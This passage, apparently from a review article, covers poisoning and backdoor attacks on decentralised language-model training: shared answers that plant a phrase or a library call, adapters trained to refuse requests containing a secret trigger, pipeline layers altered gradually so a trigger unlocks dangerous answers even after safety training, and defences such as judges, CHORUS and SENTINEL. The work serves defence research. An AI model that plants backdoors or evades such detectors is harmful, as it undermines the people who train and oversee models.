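The judge that was best at detecting the phrase also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. Rejecting an honest solution does more harm than ignoring it, because its reward of zero can fall below the group's average, and training then makes that solution less likely. The largest judge often missed the phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics.

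The false sum spread for a surprisingly long time, given that the judge accepted only 1.5% of such answers. The attacker sent 96 answers per iteration, so about one poisoned answer may have got through each time. Training actively discourages a rejected answer under horizontal sharing, because it competes with correct honest ones. Under vertical sharing, if the judge rejects an attacker's whole group, all the rewards are zero and the models learn nothing from it.

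The evidence on code is contradictory. The paper reports that the judge completely prevented the library attack, but Gensyn's post says the defence was not used successfully on coding tasks.

None of the attackers adapted to the defences. An adaptive attacker might add text that persuades the judge to accept its answers, or build its message only from tokens in the top 50. Two simpler defences failed even against these attackers. A penalty for moving away from the original model barely slowed the phrase attack and impaired normal learning. When the models in training acted as their own judges, they came to accept everything, because they earned rewards for solving problems but not for spotting attacks.

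### A behaviour instead of an exact model

Defences for averaged models usually assume that a harmful model lies far from the honest ones, or that it can do little damage if a filter limits its distance. Text has no comparable measure of distance, and a model may learn most from an unusual answer. GRPO also assumes that an answer with a high reward is worth imitating in full. The attack works because the reward depends on the result, but training reinforces every token in the answer.

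This weakness is harder to exploit when one organisation generates all the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoning of human preference data, because it uses none. Exchanging answers with strangers gives attackers another way to influence training.

GRPO limits the weight of each answer in the update. In a group of 12, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, so an attacker cannot gain influence by sending an enormous value. But the attacker can still push in the same direction in every iteration, as it can against clipping with a fixed radius.

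The attacker can teach a phrase or a habit but, unlike in the state-override attack, cannot dictate the whole model. It does not need to know the other participants' models. Nor does it need to cancel the honest answers, because the others can learn mathematics from those and the phrase from the attacker's. It can also send everyone the same text, so reliable broadcast would not stop it. The experiments did not test excluding a chosen participant.

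### Backdoors in shared language-model adapters

An attacker can also impose a behaviour when participants average parameters. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* with language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The 16 participants kept the main model fixed and exchanged only adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters. The single attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a secret trigger word.

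Each participant averaged its own adapter with those of three neighbours, so the attacker's adapter had a weight of 1/4 in each neighbour's average. After 24 rounds, these neighbours refused between 48% and 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and data. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant refused an average of 78% of these requests over three runs. Its refusal rate had stayed near normal for the first twelve rounds, so an early check would have found little wrong.

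The defence, called CHORUS, combines two tests of each received adapter. In one, the receiver includes an example of a refusal in the prompt and counts how often the adapter copies it. A backdoored adapter copies it more often, and the sender's neighbours vote on the results. The other test checks for memorised sentences. Showing a model a sentence normally makes the model much more likely to produce it, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it. In runs with one to three attackers, the increase in likelihood for attackers' adapters was at most 2.4% of the increase for the receiver's own adapter, while for honest adapters it was at least 11%.

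CHORUS detected every malicious adapter in the main tests and reduced the refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters but made training take three to four times as long. An attacker that trained specifically to pass the copying test succeeded by round 15, but the memory test still detected it. Biswas and colleagues tested such an attacker only once, and every backdoor they used caused refusals. The vote also requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood.

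### When each participant holds only part of the model

A large language model may not fit on one participant's computer. In pipeline-parallel training, each participant therefore holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. There may be no other copies of those layers to average with, so an attacker can change its part of the model directly.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a 1-billion-parameter model into four parts and gave the attacker the second. Before training, the attacker prepared a version of its part that made the model answer dangerous requests containing a trigger word. During training on financial conversations, the attacker added a tenth of the difference between the prepared and original versions to its layers every 25 steps, until it had added the full difference.

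The share of safe responses to dangerous requests containing the trigger fell from 80% to 6%, while performance on the financial data hardly changed. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests after further safety training, but the same training removed it when the attacker added the whole difference at once. The attacker had to know the original model and which layers it would hold, but it never saw the model's input or output text.

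In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) propose placing trusted checkers between the parts of a pipeline. The checkers compare each participant's output with a running average and ban participants that deviate too often. In tests with up to 176 participants and models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method was generally good at detecting attacks meant to disrupt training. Weak attacks sometimes went undetected, but they had little effect on the training loss.

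That is less reassuring for backdoors, which are designed to leave ordinary performance intact. The method also needs several copies of each part, with attackers controlling fewer than half of them. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker held the only copy of its part.

### Open networks and known incidents

All these attacks took place in experiments. As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have imposed a behaviour on a language model through a live decentralised training run. This is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor could have gone unnoticed.

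Live networks do have to deal with unreliable and dishonest participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters in a network that anyone could join and that paid participants for useful updates. A validator estimates an update's value from how much it reduces the model's loss $L$ on sample data $D$:

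$$L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D),$$

where $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta$ the proposed update and $\beta$ a small step size. The system also scales all accepted updates to the same length. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice, but their term covers faults as well as attacks. They acknowledge that malicious participants may go undetected. A backdoor could pass this loss test, as it could UBAR's.

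The run that produced *Covenant-72B* used a later version of this system. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It left out some updates that looked poor or dishonest, for example because a participant seemed to have copied someone else's work. Copying lets a participant get paid without doing the training. The account of the run mentions no attempt to poison the model.

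Money could also attract attackers to networks that exchange answers. In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of test deployments but of no active system that paid people for decentralised reinforcement learning. Gensyn's main network went live on 22 April 2026, according to *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but its first application was a prediction market. According to Gensyn's *RL Swarm* page, all RL Swarm participants have trained on writing code since a release called CodeZero. A planted library call could do real damage in such tasks, and the two accounts of the judge defence also disagree about code.
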